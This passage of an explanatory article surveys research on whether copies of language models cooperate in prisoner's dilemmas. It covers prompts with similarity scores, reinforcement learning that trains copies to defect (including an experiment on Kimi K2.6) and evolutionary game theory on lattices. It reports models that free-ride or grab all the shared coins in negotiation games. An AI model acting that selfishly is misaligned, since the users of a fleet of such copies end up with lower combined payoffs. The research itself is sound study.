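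Joint defection is also an equilibrium, since a principal gains nothing by choosing a policy that cooperates with similar ones if the other policy always defects. This makes the cooperative equilibrium hard to reach by training. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* trained two neural networks on a more complicated dilemma, where the payoff was −1 for joint cooperation and −5 for joint defection. The networks took turns learning to respond as well as possible to each other. In 26 runs from random starting points, they generally ended up defecting, with an average payoff of about −5.3.

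The researchers then pretrained each network to do well against both its own copy and randomly generated opponents. This produced almost full cooperation, but the networks quickly unlearned part of it once they began adapting to each other. In the end, 26 of 28 runs reached partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.8.

### What language models do with a similarity score

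Kundu and colleagues tested whether language models would use such a number without special training. Each payoff was 1 higher than in the running example. They told each model to maximise its own points and said that the other agent's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to its own. They varied the percentage from 0 to 100 in steps of ten and collected ten answers from each model at each level. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

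| Model | Cooperation as the stated similarity rises from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B** | Rises from never to always, with a sharp switch |
| **Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20** | Rises from never to always over several levels |
| **Qwen 3.5 27B** | Rises from never to always |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | Peaks at 70% when similarity is 80%, then falls to zero |
| **GPT-5.4 mini** | Never cooperates |
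| **GPT-4o** | Mixes both choices throughout, cooperating slightly more as similarity rises |

The six models in the first three rows reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80% similarity. With only ten answers per level, Haiku's peak of 70% is a rough figure, but its fall to zero is hard to attribute to chance.

The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated out of self-interest. Kundu and colleagues had another model check the reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Maximising one's own payoff was important throughout, while concern for the players' combined payoff was mostly absent. Superrational arguments became more common as similarity rose, and appeared in up to 96% of the reasoning.

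The models interpreted the percentage differently. Qwen, for example, treated a 40% similar opponent as one that would copy its choice 40% of the time and otherwise defect, which makes the threshold for cooperating 1/2. Haiku, in one answer at 80%, treated an opponent that didn't match its choice as doing the opposite. In the units of the running example, it calculated a payoff of 0.6 for cooperating and 0.4 for defecting, and it cooperated. Haiku's interpretation makes the threshold 3/4, because an opponent that matches 75% of the time cooperates with probability 0.75 if the player cooperates and 0.25 if the player defects, a difference of 1/2. These two interpretations may partly explain why most models needed more than 50% similarity to cooperate.

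At 100% similarity, Haiku and GPT-5.4 mini reasoned that both players will defect because they think alike and defecting is the dominant strategy. So for these two models, stronger assurance that the other player is a copy only strengthens the prediction that both will defect.

Changing the payoffs mostly had the effect the theory predicts. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 leaves c/b at 1/2, and the choices hardly changed. Raising b to 5 or 10 while keeping c at 1 lowers the threshold to 1/5 or 1/10, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma almost always cooperated once similarity reached 10% to 30%. When Gemini could reason at greater length, its switch to cooperation became sharp, as the theory also predicts.

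In theory, the similarity threshold for cooperation is still 1/2 in a three-player public goods game, but Haiku stopped cooperating altogether when a third player was added. DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time, and only Gemini still cooperated at high rates from 60% similarity. The models may have focused on the chance that both of the others would cooperate, which is only 25% at 50% similarity. But contributions to the pot add up, so the decision should depend on the expected number of other players who make the same choice.

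The wording of the prompt also affected cooperation. When the prompt gave the percentage by which the players differed, Haiku always defected, and Gemma cooperated only if the difference was zero. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated even when they were told that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

Kundu and colleagues then told the models where the score supposedly came from. It made little difference whether the source was a set of decision problems or a questionnaire about career interests. Gemini and Haiku even cooperated when the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls that had nothing to do with either player. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognised such scores as meaningless, but at 100% they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time. A high score can therefore induce cooperation without giving any reason for it. (Naming a source also removed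 Haiku's fall at high similarity, so whether a fleet of Haiku copies would defect together may depend on a few sentences in the prompt.)

### Scores from real behaviour

To test the effect of realistic scores, Kundu and colleagues compared five of the models on 150 questions from each of four tests. They based one score on how often two models gave the same answer, and another on a model's judgment of how similar they were after it read the other's answers and reasoning. The models then played one another, seeing only the score. In the table, 0 is the payoff for joint defection and 1 is the payoff for joint cooperation. Because each act of cooperation adds 1 to the players' total, the average payoff also equals the share of cooperative choices.

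| Test behind the score | Score from matching answers | Score from a model's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Moral dilemmas** | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| **Personality questions** | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| **Newcomb-like problems** | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| **Expert-level exam questions** | 0.02 | 0.62 |

The two kinds of score differed widely on the exam questions. The models often gave different answers, so their matching score was low and they nearly always defected. But when they read each other's work, they judged themselves to be quite similar and mostly cooperated. The most successful score came from reading only the other model's explanations on the personality test. In a rough comparison with earlier results, it did about as well as letting agents make contracts.

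A high rate of matching answers is weak grounds for cooperating, even when the answers come from the game itself. Suppose two agents each cooperate 5% of the time, independently. They make the same choice 90.5% of the time, mostly by both defecting, but neither agent's choice is evidence about the other's. EDT relies on q(C) − q(D), which is how much more likely the other agent is to cooperate given that one cooperates rather than defects, and that difference is zero here.

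### Inferring similarity from experience

Agents might also work out for themselves how similar they are. In the standard theory of learning agents, an agent predicts its surroundings, including other agents, but treats its own policy as separate. Meulemans and colleagues instead study "embedded" agents, which use a single model to predict both their own actions and their surroundings. AI agents built on language models are somewhat like this, since they can predict both their actions and what they will observe.

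An embedded agent is uncertain about its own decision-making. If it thinks another agent may work the same way, because they share a base model or arrived at the same solution separately, its own inclination to cooperate is evidence about what the other will do. The most general version of the agent also favours simpler descriptions of the world. Describing two similar agents takes less information than describing two different ones, so this agent gives similarity more weight before it has seen any evidence.

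Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents converge on approximately a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is best given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its behaviour is linked to the others'. The proof requires that the possibilities each agent considers include the true description of the world, with the agent in it. The agent must also be uncertain about itself, because an agent that already knew its exact cooperation rate would learn nothing from choosing.

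*A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental support. Agents built on foundation models consistently settled into stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas when they planned optimally. They inferred their similarity from earlier games against each other, or from how each had played against the same third parties. Such a history is better evidence of similarity than a score based on coin tosses, but an agent can also learn from it what its partner tends to do, which makes it harder to tell how much of the cooperation comes from similarity.

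### Capability and evidential reasoning

More capable models seem to lean towards evidential decision theory (EDT). Kundu and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which reports that more capable models had more favourable attitudes towards EDT. Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and others earlier found the same trend using a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems.

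Cooper examined the questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT. A model could answer 16 of them in the causal way without accepting CDT. On 13 of the other 17, Cooper thinks FDT leads to the same answer as EDT, so a preference for FDT can't explain why Opus departed from EDT. One of these 13 was a disguised smoking lesion problem, in which Opus chose the equivalent of not smoking, although both EDT and FDT favour smoking if one accepts the tickle defence.

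The trend may not make copies cooperate. Kundu and colleagues chose relatively cheap models, so their results don't show what the most capable ones would do. The two that defected at 100% similarity, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, are small models, but so are Gemma and Qwen, which cooperated. Attitudes to decision theory are also not the same as choices in a game, and reinforcement learning can change both. A capable model that accepts EDT may also understand that EDT gives it no reason to cooperate with a copy if it knows its own cooperation rate.

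## How reinforcement learning can teach copies to defect

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and an update to the weights makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Developers now use it widely to train language models to reason. If the answers are moves in a prisoner's dilemma and the other player is a copy of the same model, this training can teach the model to defect, even though every copy then scores lower than if all had cooperated.

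### Scoring attempts against one another

A common version is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. According to *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), Shao and colleagues introduced it in 2024, and DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model R1. In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), Rad, Filom and colleagues divide each round of training into four steps.

1. Sample several independent attempts at the same prompt from the current model.
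2. Give each attempt a score.
3. Subtract the group's average score from each attempt's score. (GRPO also divides by the spread of the scores, which changes the size of the result but not its sign.)
4. Adjust the weights so that attempts with a positive result become more likely and attempts with a negative result become less likely.

Suppose the prompt describes a prisoner's dilemma against a copy, with b = 2 and c = 1, and the model cooperates in 90% of its attempts. Each attempt's score is its average payoff against the other attempts in the group. In a large group, a cooperator averages about 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, and a defector about 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8. The group's average is 0.9. Defecting attempts score 0.9 above that average and cooperating attempts 0.1 below it, so the update makes defection more likely. The next round starts with less cooperation, but defectors still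 outscore cooperators, so the update again favors defection.

| Attempts that cooperate | Cooperator's score | Defector's score | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **90%** | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| **50%** | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **10%** | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A defector always scores 1 more than a cooperator in the same group. But once cooperation has fallen to 10% of attempts, a defector scores 0.2, less than a cooperator scored at the start.

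The result holds for any prisoner's dilemma and any group size. If k of n attempts cooperate, a defector faces k cooperators and n − k − 1 other defectors, while a cooperator faces k − 1 other cooperators and n − k defectors. The defector's total payoff exceeds the cooperator's by

k(T − R) + (R − P) + (n − k)(P − S).

All three differences in brackets are positive in a prisoner's dilemma, so a defector always scores higher than a cooperator. In the donation game, the gap per opponent is c + b/(n − 1), or about 1.13 in a group of 16. It is slightly more than c because no attempt plays against itself, so a defector faces one more cooperator than a cooperator does.

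If every attempt makes the same choice, every score equals the average and the weights don't change, whether the whole group cooperates or defects. The model learns to defect because the update credits an attempt only with the effect of its own choice on its own score. If the model's cooperation rate rises by one percentage point, each copy loses 0.01 by cooperating more often and gains 0.02 because the others do, but the update includes only the loss. Training on raw scores, without subtracting the average, would also lead to defection, with more noise, because defectors have the higher raw scores too.

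### A population that exists only during training

Rad and colleagues show that GRPO behaves much like natural selection. In the replicator equation, a standard model of evolution, a type becomes more common if its fitness is above the population average and less common if it is below. With the payoffs of the donation game, the share x of cooperators changes at the rate −cx(1 − x), so it falls toward zero. Rad and colleagues derived their version for tasks with right and wrong answers, where one attempt's score doesn't depend on what the others do. In their version, the shares change at a different speed, but the direction still depends on which type scores higher, and in a prisoner's dilemma defectors always score higher.

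The attempts sampled for one prompt are thus a small well-mixed population. They vary because the model draws its answers at random, each meets all the others, and the update selects the ones that earn more. (Matching like with like would change the result. If a group of four has two cooperators and two defectors, and each plays only one other, there is a one in three chance that the cooperators meet each other and score higher. Over many random pairings the defectors still win.)

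Selection ends with training. Copies of the finished model may still choose differently by chance, but when one copy earns more by defecting, defection doesn't become more common in the fleet. The fleet keeps the cooperation rate it had when training ended.

Rad and colleagues point out that an answer with no initial probability can never appear in the sample, so this kind of training can't reinforce it. In theory, a model that always cooperated would keep cooperating, because it would never try defecting and so never receive the higher reward for it.

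### The experiment on Kimi

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a LessWrong post from August 2026, describes an experiment in which researchers trained a real model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, in this way. They used 32 prompts, each describing a one-shot game against another instance with the same weights and prompt. In one, two vendors at a one-day fair each chose whether to hold the standard price or slash it. The prompts avoided words such as "prisoner" and "cooperate", but Kimi reliably recognised the game. The researchers chose prompts on which its initial cooperation rate varied. At each of 70 steps, they sampled 16 attempts per prompt and scored each against the other 15.

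In one attempt from the first training step, Kimi worked out that slashing its price was the dominant strategy. It then reasoned that an identical vendor would make the same decision, and it held its price. Kimi could already produce both arguments, so training only had to change how often it acted on each.

The researchers mainly wanted to know whether the training would affect Kimi's opinions as well as its moves. They asked it 1,000 times for its favourite decision theory, and after training it was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory (CDT). They also gave it the 130 questions that Oesterheld, Cooper and others wrote to measure attitudes to decision theory. Twenty-four of its answers changed from fitting only evidential decision theory (EDT) to fitting only CDT, and two changed the other way.

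Only three of the 24 questions were prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Seven involved a predictor, eight involved several parties, three were stag hunts and three were abstract, so the change spread beyond the game that Kimi had practised. Kimi's answers also depended on the wording of the question. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, Kimi never said yes in 20 tries before training and said yes 18 times afterwards. But when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that game, it never said yes, before or after training. It reasoned its way to agreeing with most of the forum's users that cooperation is rational.

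The researchers say they have shown only that the effect is possible. They designed the environments to produce it cheaply, and they think it very unlikely that a company would train a model on games that mirror the twin prisoner's dilemma so directly. They have no good estimate of how large the effect would be in real training, which might include far more multi-agent training than their experiment but with a weaker and noisier push towards causal decision theory. Developers might also easily override the effect by training for the attitudes they want.

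### Was Kimi wrong to defect?

Kimi's defection may have been the right choice in this setting. The attempts were sampled independently from the same weights, so one attempt's choice had no effect on how often the others cooperated. A commenter on the post who generally prefers functional decision theory (FDT) thought that even FDT-like theories should probably recommend defecting here. EDT also recommends defecting if the model knows its own cooperation rate. On this view, Kimi learned to make a correct choice and then adopted the theory that most simply justifies it.

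Another commenter objected that a training method has failed if it lowers the average reward, as it did here, and compared it to teaching a model to pull the wrong lever. The reply was that the trained model would do better than the original against the same opponent. Both points are correct. Against an opponent that cooperates 90% of the time, a model that always defects earns 1.8, while one that also cooperates 90% of the time earns 0.9. But copies in a fleet don't face a fixed opponent, because each training update changes all of them. If the copies mostly meet each other, their users get the lower average reward.

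### What value-based learners settle on

The problem also arises outside GRPO. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies settings in which the reward depends on the agent's policy as well as its action. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the closed box contains 10 with a probability equal to the agent's probability of taking only that box. The other box always contains 5. An agent that always takes only the closed box earns 10, and an agent that always takes both earns 5. But for any given policy, taking both boxes on a particular occasion earns 5 more than taking only the closed box.

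Their theorem concerns value-based learners, which estimate the reward of each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. Suppose such a learner settles on a policy, its estimates for that policy become accurate, and it eventually takes almost only the actions it rates highest. The policy must then be ratifiable, meaning that every action the agent takes under it is the best available, given that the agent has that policy. Taking one box is not ratifiable, because an agent known to take one box would gain by taking both.

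When the opponent follows the same policy in a symmetric game, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it forms a Nash equilibrium with itself. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against a copy, that leaves only defection. The condition does less harm in a coordination game. If two copies get 2 each for both choosing *a*, 1 each for both choosing *b* and nothing for a mismatch, always choosing *a* is ratifiable, and it is also the best policy they could have. (So is always choosing *b*, which means they can still get stuck on the worse option.)

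The theorem doesn't guarantee that a learner will settle on any policy, and in some problems it can't. It also doesn't cover policy-gradient methods such as GRPO, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, so the case against GRPO rests on the calculation above and on experiments. If the learner stops trying actions it doesn't already favour, it can go on always cooperating, because it may never find out the payoff for defecting.

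One way around the problem is to score whole policies instead of single actions. A commenter on the Kimi post suggested evolution strategies, a method that makes small random changes to a model's weights and favours those that score well. If both players receive the same change, a version that cooperates 95% of the time earns 0.95 against itself, while one that cooperates 85% of the time earns 0.85, so selection favours cooperation. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) also gives the theorem as a reason to evaluate policies more directly.

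### Shared rewards and exploitation

A simpler remedy is to reward every copy during training for the players' combined payoff, as if the copies had one owner. If copies cooperate 90% of the time, a cooperating attempt then scores 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9 on average and a defecting one scores 0.9, so training reinforces cooperation.

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) compared training on individual and combined rewards. They first trained several open Qwen, Llama and Gemma models to maximise their own rewards in three two-player games. One was a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the choices renamed A and B. Repetition lets players punish defection, so cooperation could have earned higher rewards, but all the models drifted towards defecting.

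In another game, two players exchanged messages and then divided some coins. Each coin was worth 10 to one player and 1 to the other, and neither knew at first which of them valued the coins more. The models learned to report their private information honestly but then claim all the coins. They averaged 27.5 per round against each other, while models trained on the combined reward averaged 49.9. When the two kinds played each other, the cooperative models got 17.5 and the selfish ones got 50.6. Training on a combined reward therefore works well for copies that only play each other, but it can produce agents that outsiders can easily exploit.

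Piche and colleagues had more success with Advantage Alignment. This method reinforces actions that help the partner when recent rounds have gone well for the agent, and actions that hurt the partner when they have gone badly. Agents trained this way averaged 41.6 against each other in the coin game and lost narrowly to selfish agents, 26.2 to 30.0. The method is not yet reliable, since two of eight training runs still ended in selfish play and three runs with Olmo 3, a model from another family, broke down into garbled output.

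### Does reasoning training already make models free-ride?

Companies train reasoning models largely on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, where there is no other player to exploit. But some evidence suggests that these models cooperate less. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents running the same model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each round, an agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared pot, which grew by 60% before its members split it equally. With all seven in one pot, a contributor got back only 0.23 tokens for each one it put in. Agents could instead choose a pot whose members could pay to reward or punish one another.

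| Model | Type | Average contribution, out of 20 | Choices to give 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | Traditional | 18.7 | 0% |
| **GPT-4o mini** | Traditional | 14.9 | 0% |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | Traditional | 14.3 | 0% |
| **GPT-4o** | Traditional | 13.7 | 0% |
| **o3-mini, high effort** | Reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| **o3-mini, medium effort** | Reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| **o3-mini, low effort** | Reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
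| **o1-preview** | Reasoning | 9.2 | 51% |
| **o1-mini** | Reasoning | 5.4 | 69% |

Every reasoning model gave less than every traditional one, but not all of them free-rode. At low and medium effort, o3-mini mostly gave a fixed, moderate amount. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort each come from a single run. All five reasoning entries are OpenAI models, so the gap could partly reflect how OpenAI trained them.

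*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) offers a closer comparison because it pairs reasoning and non-reasoning models from the same family. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of 100 trials and the reasoning model o1 in 16. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96 and its "Thinking" version in 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly changed, cooperating in 100 trials without extended thinking and 96 with it. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with GRPO, never cooperated, but its non-reasoning counterpart did so only three times.

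Li and Shirado also found that cooperation can fall without further training. In a public goods game, GPT-4o cooperated 96% of the time when it answered directly and 33% of the time when a prompt led it through 15 steps of reasoning. A reasoning model may therefore defect because it reasons for longer before choosing, not because reinforcement learning has made it more selfish.

*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested seven families of open models at three points in training: after initial training on text, after training on example answers, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Three copies of each model played a donation game for 200 rounds and could see up to the last 40. Cooperation averaged about 54% at the first point, 14% at the second and 10% at the third, so most of the fall came from training on example answers, before any reinforcement learning. The initial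 54% may not mean much, since it barely changed with the payoffs and is close to what random choice would give. In one family tested at seven stages, a later round of reinforcement learning even raised cooperation.

Newer models don't consistently free-ride either. *Coopshift* covers fairly small models, but *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested three reasoning models, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2. They cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% of the time with extortionate ones. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), four frontier models from Anthropic cooperated about 70% of the time, while OpenAI's two newest small models did so 1.5% to 6.3% of the time. Such large differences between companies suggest that cooperation depends heavily on what each company's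 training rewards.

The most capable models still lean away from CDT. The researchers who trained Kimi asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for their favourite decision theory 100 times each, and both chose FDT every time. A developer of the decision theory questions sees the general trend as a sign that AI companies have not yet done much of the multi-agent training that would teach their models to defect.

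## How cooperation survives or fails on a regular lattice

In a well-mixed population, as among the attempts sampled in reinforcement learning, defectors take over because they meet cooperators as often as cooperators do but avoid the cost. A lattice can make these encounters unequal. Suppose that on average a fraction x_C of a cooperator's neighbours cooperate, and a fraction x_D of a defector's neighbours do. Per meeting, a cooperator earns b·x_C − c and a defector earns b·x_D, so cooperators earn more when

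x_C − x_D > c/b.

In a well-mixed population the difference is zero. In the running example, with b = 2 and c = 1, it has to be more than 1/2. Biologists call this tendency of cooperators to meet each other assortment. Doebeli and Hauert (2005), in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, consider it essential to any mechanism that promotes cooperation.

In network reciprocity, a player who copies a neighbour ends up next to someone with the same strategy. This assortment groups cooperators into clusters, where they receive most of the benefits they produce. Despite the name, players don't need to return favours or remember them.

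### Nowak and May's model

Martin Nowak and Robert May published the best-known model of this kind in 1992. Each player sits on a square grid and either cooperates with all its neighbours or defects against all of them. Each round has two steps.

1. Every player plays the eight players around it, on the squares that a chess king could reach in one move, and adds up its payoffs.
2. Every player looks for the best-paid of its neighbours and copies that neighbour's strategy if the neighbour earned more than it did. All the players switch at the same moment.

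Two cooperators get R = 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets T, which is between 1 and 2. A player who meets a defector gets 0 whether they defect (P) or cooperate (S), which makes this a borderline prisoner's dilemma. Nowak (2006), in *Spatial Games*, restores the strict ranking P > S by giving two defectors a tiny positive payoff, which barely changes the results.

Copying can't create a new strategy, so a grid that starts with only defectors never changes. If both strategies are present, the outcome depends on T and on how they are arranged. A cooperator's total is a whole number from 0 to 8, and a defector's is a whole multiple of T. A small change in T therefore has no effect unless T crosses a ratio such as 3/2, 8/5 or 5/3, at which one total overtakes another.

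### Where cooperators meet defectors

Along a long, straight boundary between cooperators and defectors, a cooperator at the edge has five cooperating neighbours, two beside it and three behind, so it earns 5. A defector at the edge has three cooperating neighbours, so it earns 3T.

The edge defector earns 3T and its best-paid cooperating neighbour earns 5, so it switches to cooperation if 5 is more than 3T. The edge cooperator's defecting neighbours earn 3T, but the cooperators just behind it earn 8 because all their neighbours cooperate, so it switches to defection only if 3T is more than 8.

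| Temptation T | What happens to a straight boundary |
|---|---|
| **Below 5/3** | The cooperators advance by one row per round |
| **From 5/3 to 8/3** | Nothing moves |
| **Above 8/3** | The defectors advance by one row per round |

Since T is at most 2 in this model, defectors never gain ground along a straight boundary, but they can gain it at corners. A defector at the corner of a square of defectors has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5T. If T is above 8/5, that is more than any cooperator can earn. When T is between 8/5 and 5/3, cooperators therefore advance along straight edges while defectors advance at corners. According to Nowak, clusters of cooperators in this range keep growing, colliding and breaking apart, and from most starting points cooperators make up about 30% of the population.

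The same sums show how small groups fare. A lone defector among cooperators earns 8T, so all eight neighbours copy it. The nine defectors then have fewer cooperators to exploit (the one in the middle has none and earns nothing), so the group can spread further only if T is above 8/5. A lone cooperator among defectors earns nothing and disappears after one round. In a two-by-two square, each cooperator earns 3 and the best-placed defector next to them earns 2T, so the square grows if T is below 3/2. A three-by-three square grows if T is below 5/3. Above that it stops growing but survives, because the cooperator in the middle earns 8 and the other eight copy it.

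The calculation also works for the donation game. An edge cooperator earns 5b − 8c, an edge defector earns 3b, and a cooperator behind the edge earns 8(b − c). Cooperators advance if b > 4c, and defectors advance if b < 1.6c. (The first threshold agrees with the condition on assortment, since 5/8 − 3/8 = 1/4.) With b = 2 and c = 1, the three payoffs are 2, 6 and 8, so the boundary does not move. In the running example, a three-by-three block of cooperators would survive among defectors but not spread.

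### The collapse near 5/3

*Topological traps in evolutionary games* measured how much cooperation these rules produce from a random start. The grid had 10,000 players, half of them cooperators at first, and its edges wrapped around so that everyone had eight neighbours. For each value of T, the study ran 1,000 simulations of about 100 rounds on this grid and another 1,000 on a random regular network, where each player also has eight neighbours but the links are random. The table gives the average share of cooperators at the end.

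| Temptation T | Lattice | Random regular network |
|---|---|---|
| **1.00** | 94.5% | 91.4% |
| **1.15** | 88.2% | 63.5% |
| **1.45** | 88.0% | 19.0% |
| **1.55** | 88.3% | 0.3% |
| **1.60** | 43.0% | 0.2% |
| **1.65** | 20.9% | 0.3% |
| **1.67** | 0.02% | 0.4% |
| **2.00** | 0.0008% | 0.03% |

A regular lattice helps cooperation up to a threshold. With random mixing, cooperators die out at every value of T above 1. On the lattice, which has no hubs, they still make up 88% of the population at T = 1.55 and almost vanish only when T passes 5/3. Beyond that point, the population ends up nearly as badly off as if it were well-mixed. A common summary of such results, that cooperation collapses on regular networks, leaves out the comparison with random mixing.

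Above T = 5/3, the surviving cooperators are all in solid rectangles at least three squares on each side. The 1,000 runs at T = 1.67 left 226 such blocks, while only eight survived at T = 2. Once a block stands alone, it is just as stable at T = 2 as at T = 1.67, but blocks rarely form at T = 2. Stray cooperators nearby raise the earnings of the defectors around an unfinished block, and those defectors then break it up.

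The fall between 1.55 and 5/3 is harder to explain. *Topological traps* attributes it to a shortage of clusters that can grow. Three-by-three blocks still expand in this range, but the irregular clusters that did most of the spreading at lower temptation do not. At T = 1.65, an average run ended with about 65 clusters that had not settled, which suggests that cooperation might have risen further with more time. But a lack of time can't fully explain the fall. Defectors keep winning at the corners, so even Nowak's long-run figure for this range is only about 30%.

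On the random regular network, cooperation falls much earlier. A player's neighbours are rarely neighbours of each other, so cooperators can't form compact blocks. At high temptation, the surviving cooperators are usually one player and its eight neighbours. As in the three-by-three block, the central player earns 8 and the others copy it. These groups occur more often than solid blocks, which is why the random network has slightly more cooperation when temptation is above 5/3.

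Lattices may not generally be better for cooperation than random networks. Doebeli and Hauert cite simulations in which cooperators persisted over a wider range of payoffs on random regular networks than on lattices. They found this surprising because compact clusters are harder to form on random networks. The way players update their strategies may explain the difference.

A small change to the rules can also move the threshold. The textbook chapter *Spatial chaos in the Prisoner's Dilemma* reproduces Nowak and May's result that cooperators level off at about 31.8% when T = 1.85. In that version, each player also plays against itself, which gives every cooperator an extra point and every defector nothing. An edge cooperator then earns 6 instead of 5, and cooperation advances until T reaches 2. In the *Topological traps* simulations, which leave out the extra game, cooperation at T = 1.85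 is about 0.005%.

### A rule for how large the benefit must be

Nowak and May's players always copy the best-paid neighbour, however small the difference in pay. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs and social networks*, studied the opposite extreme, where payoffs have only a slight influence and chance does most of the work. They found that selection favours cooperation in the donation game when

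b/c > k,

where k is the number of neighbours each player has. Fewer neighbours make cooperation easier.

The rule assumes death-birth updating. At each step, a randomly chosen individual dies and its neighbours compete for the empty place, each with a chance proportional to its fitness. The review *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* points out that this can also describe learning. A random individual reconsiders its strategy and adopts one from its neighbours, and it is more likely to adopt a successful one.

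Fitness here is 1 − w + w × payoff. Under weak selection, w is close to zero, so someone who does badly in the game is almost as likely to win the empty place as someone who does well. The idea is that the game is only one of many things that affect an individual's success. *Intriguing effects of selection intensity on the evolution of prosocial behaviors* notes that much of the theory of cooperation assumes weak selection.

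The reason for the rule becomes clear when a cooperator and a defector compete for the same empty place.

1. Strategies spread from neighbour to neighbour, so neighbours tend to be alike. On average, the cooperator has one more cooperator among its k − 1 other neighbours than the defector has.
2. That extra cooperator is worth b.
3. The cooperator pays c for each of its k neighbours, or ck in total, and the defector pays nothing.
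4. The cooperator is therefore ahead by b − ck, which is positive when b/c is more than k.

On a lattice where each player has four neighbours, the running example fails the test. A cooperator gains 2 from the extra cooperating neighbour but loses 4 by helping all four neighbours. Even on a ring, where each player has only two neighbours, the gain and the loss are equal, so selection doesn't favour cooperation there either.

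Selection can favour cooperation even when a lone cooperator is unlikely to take over the population. If payoffs had no effect, any one individual's strategy would have a 1/N chance of eventually taking over a population of N. Selection favours cooperation if a lone cooperator among defectors has a higher chance than this and a lone defector among cooperators has a lower one. In a population of 100, a lone cooperator with only a 1.1% chance of taking over would meet the first condition.

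The mathematics also assumes that the population is much larger than k and that the network has no closed loops, but a lattice does have them. Ohtsuki and colleagues checked the rule with a million simulated runs for each case, on five types of network with 100 or 500 players. The rule was a good approximation, especially in the larger populations, but a ratio slightly above k was not always enough to favour cooperation. The rule also held roughly on networks with hubs, where k was the average number of neighbours.

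### Who competes with whom

Ohtsuki and colleagues also tried two other update rules. In imitation updating, a randomly chosen player either keeps its own strategy or copies a neighbour's, with the odds again depending on fitness. This helps defectors, because a defector next to cooperators does well and so is less likely to change. In birth-death updating, one individual from the whole population reproduces at each step, with fitter individuals more likely to do so, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour.

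| Network | Death-birth | Imitation | Birth-death |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ring, two neighbours** | b/c above 2 | b/c above 4 | Never favours cooperation |
| **Lattice, four neighbours** | b/c above 4 | b/c above 6 | Never favours cooperation |
| **Lattice, eight neighbours** | b/c above 8 | b/c above 10 | Never favours cooperation |

Under birth-death updating, a cooperator at the boundary competes with the defector next to it. The cooperator again has one more cooperator among its other neighbours, but the defector has the cooperator itself as a neighbour, so the two receive the same benefits. Only the cooperator gives up c for each of its k neighbours, so its payoff is lower by ck however large the benefit is. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, showed that on regular networks with weak selection, birth-death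 updating never favours cooperation, however many cooperators there are at the start and however they are arranged.

Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013), in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, find this troubling. The two rules differ only in whether birth or death comes first, and births and deaths don't strictly alternate in real populations.

Whether payoffs influence the first or second step matters more than whether birth or death comes first. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* compares four rules for a class of networks that includes regular ones, varying which event comes first and whether payoffs influence who reproduces or who dies. Structure can help cooperators if payoffs influence the second step, but if they influence the first, the condition for cooperators to succeed is the same as in a well-mixed population, and cooperation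 is never favoured. In the first step, everyone in the population competes with everyone else. In the second, only the neighbours of one individual compete, and they needn't be next to each other, which removes the advantage a defector gets from exploiting the cooperator it competes with.

The timing of updates can be just as important. Huberman and Glance (1993), in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, repeated one of Nowak and May's simulations, which starts with a single defector in the middle of a 99-by-99 grid of cooperators. When all the players updated together, cooperators and defectors formed a symmetrical pattern and both survived. When they updated one at a time, everyone was defecting within about a hundred generations. Huberman and Glance argued that one-at-a-time updating is more realistic, since people and animals seldom act in step. They also let players respond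 to out-of-date scores and found that longer delays led to more cooperation.

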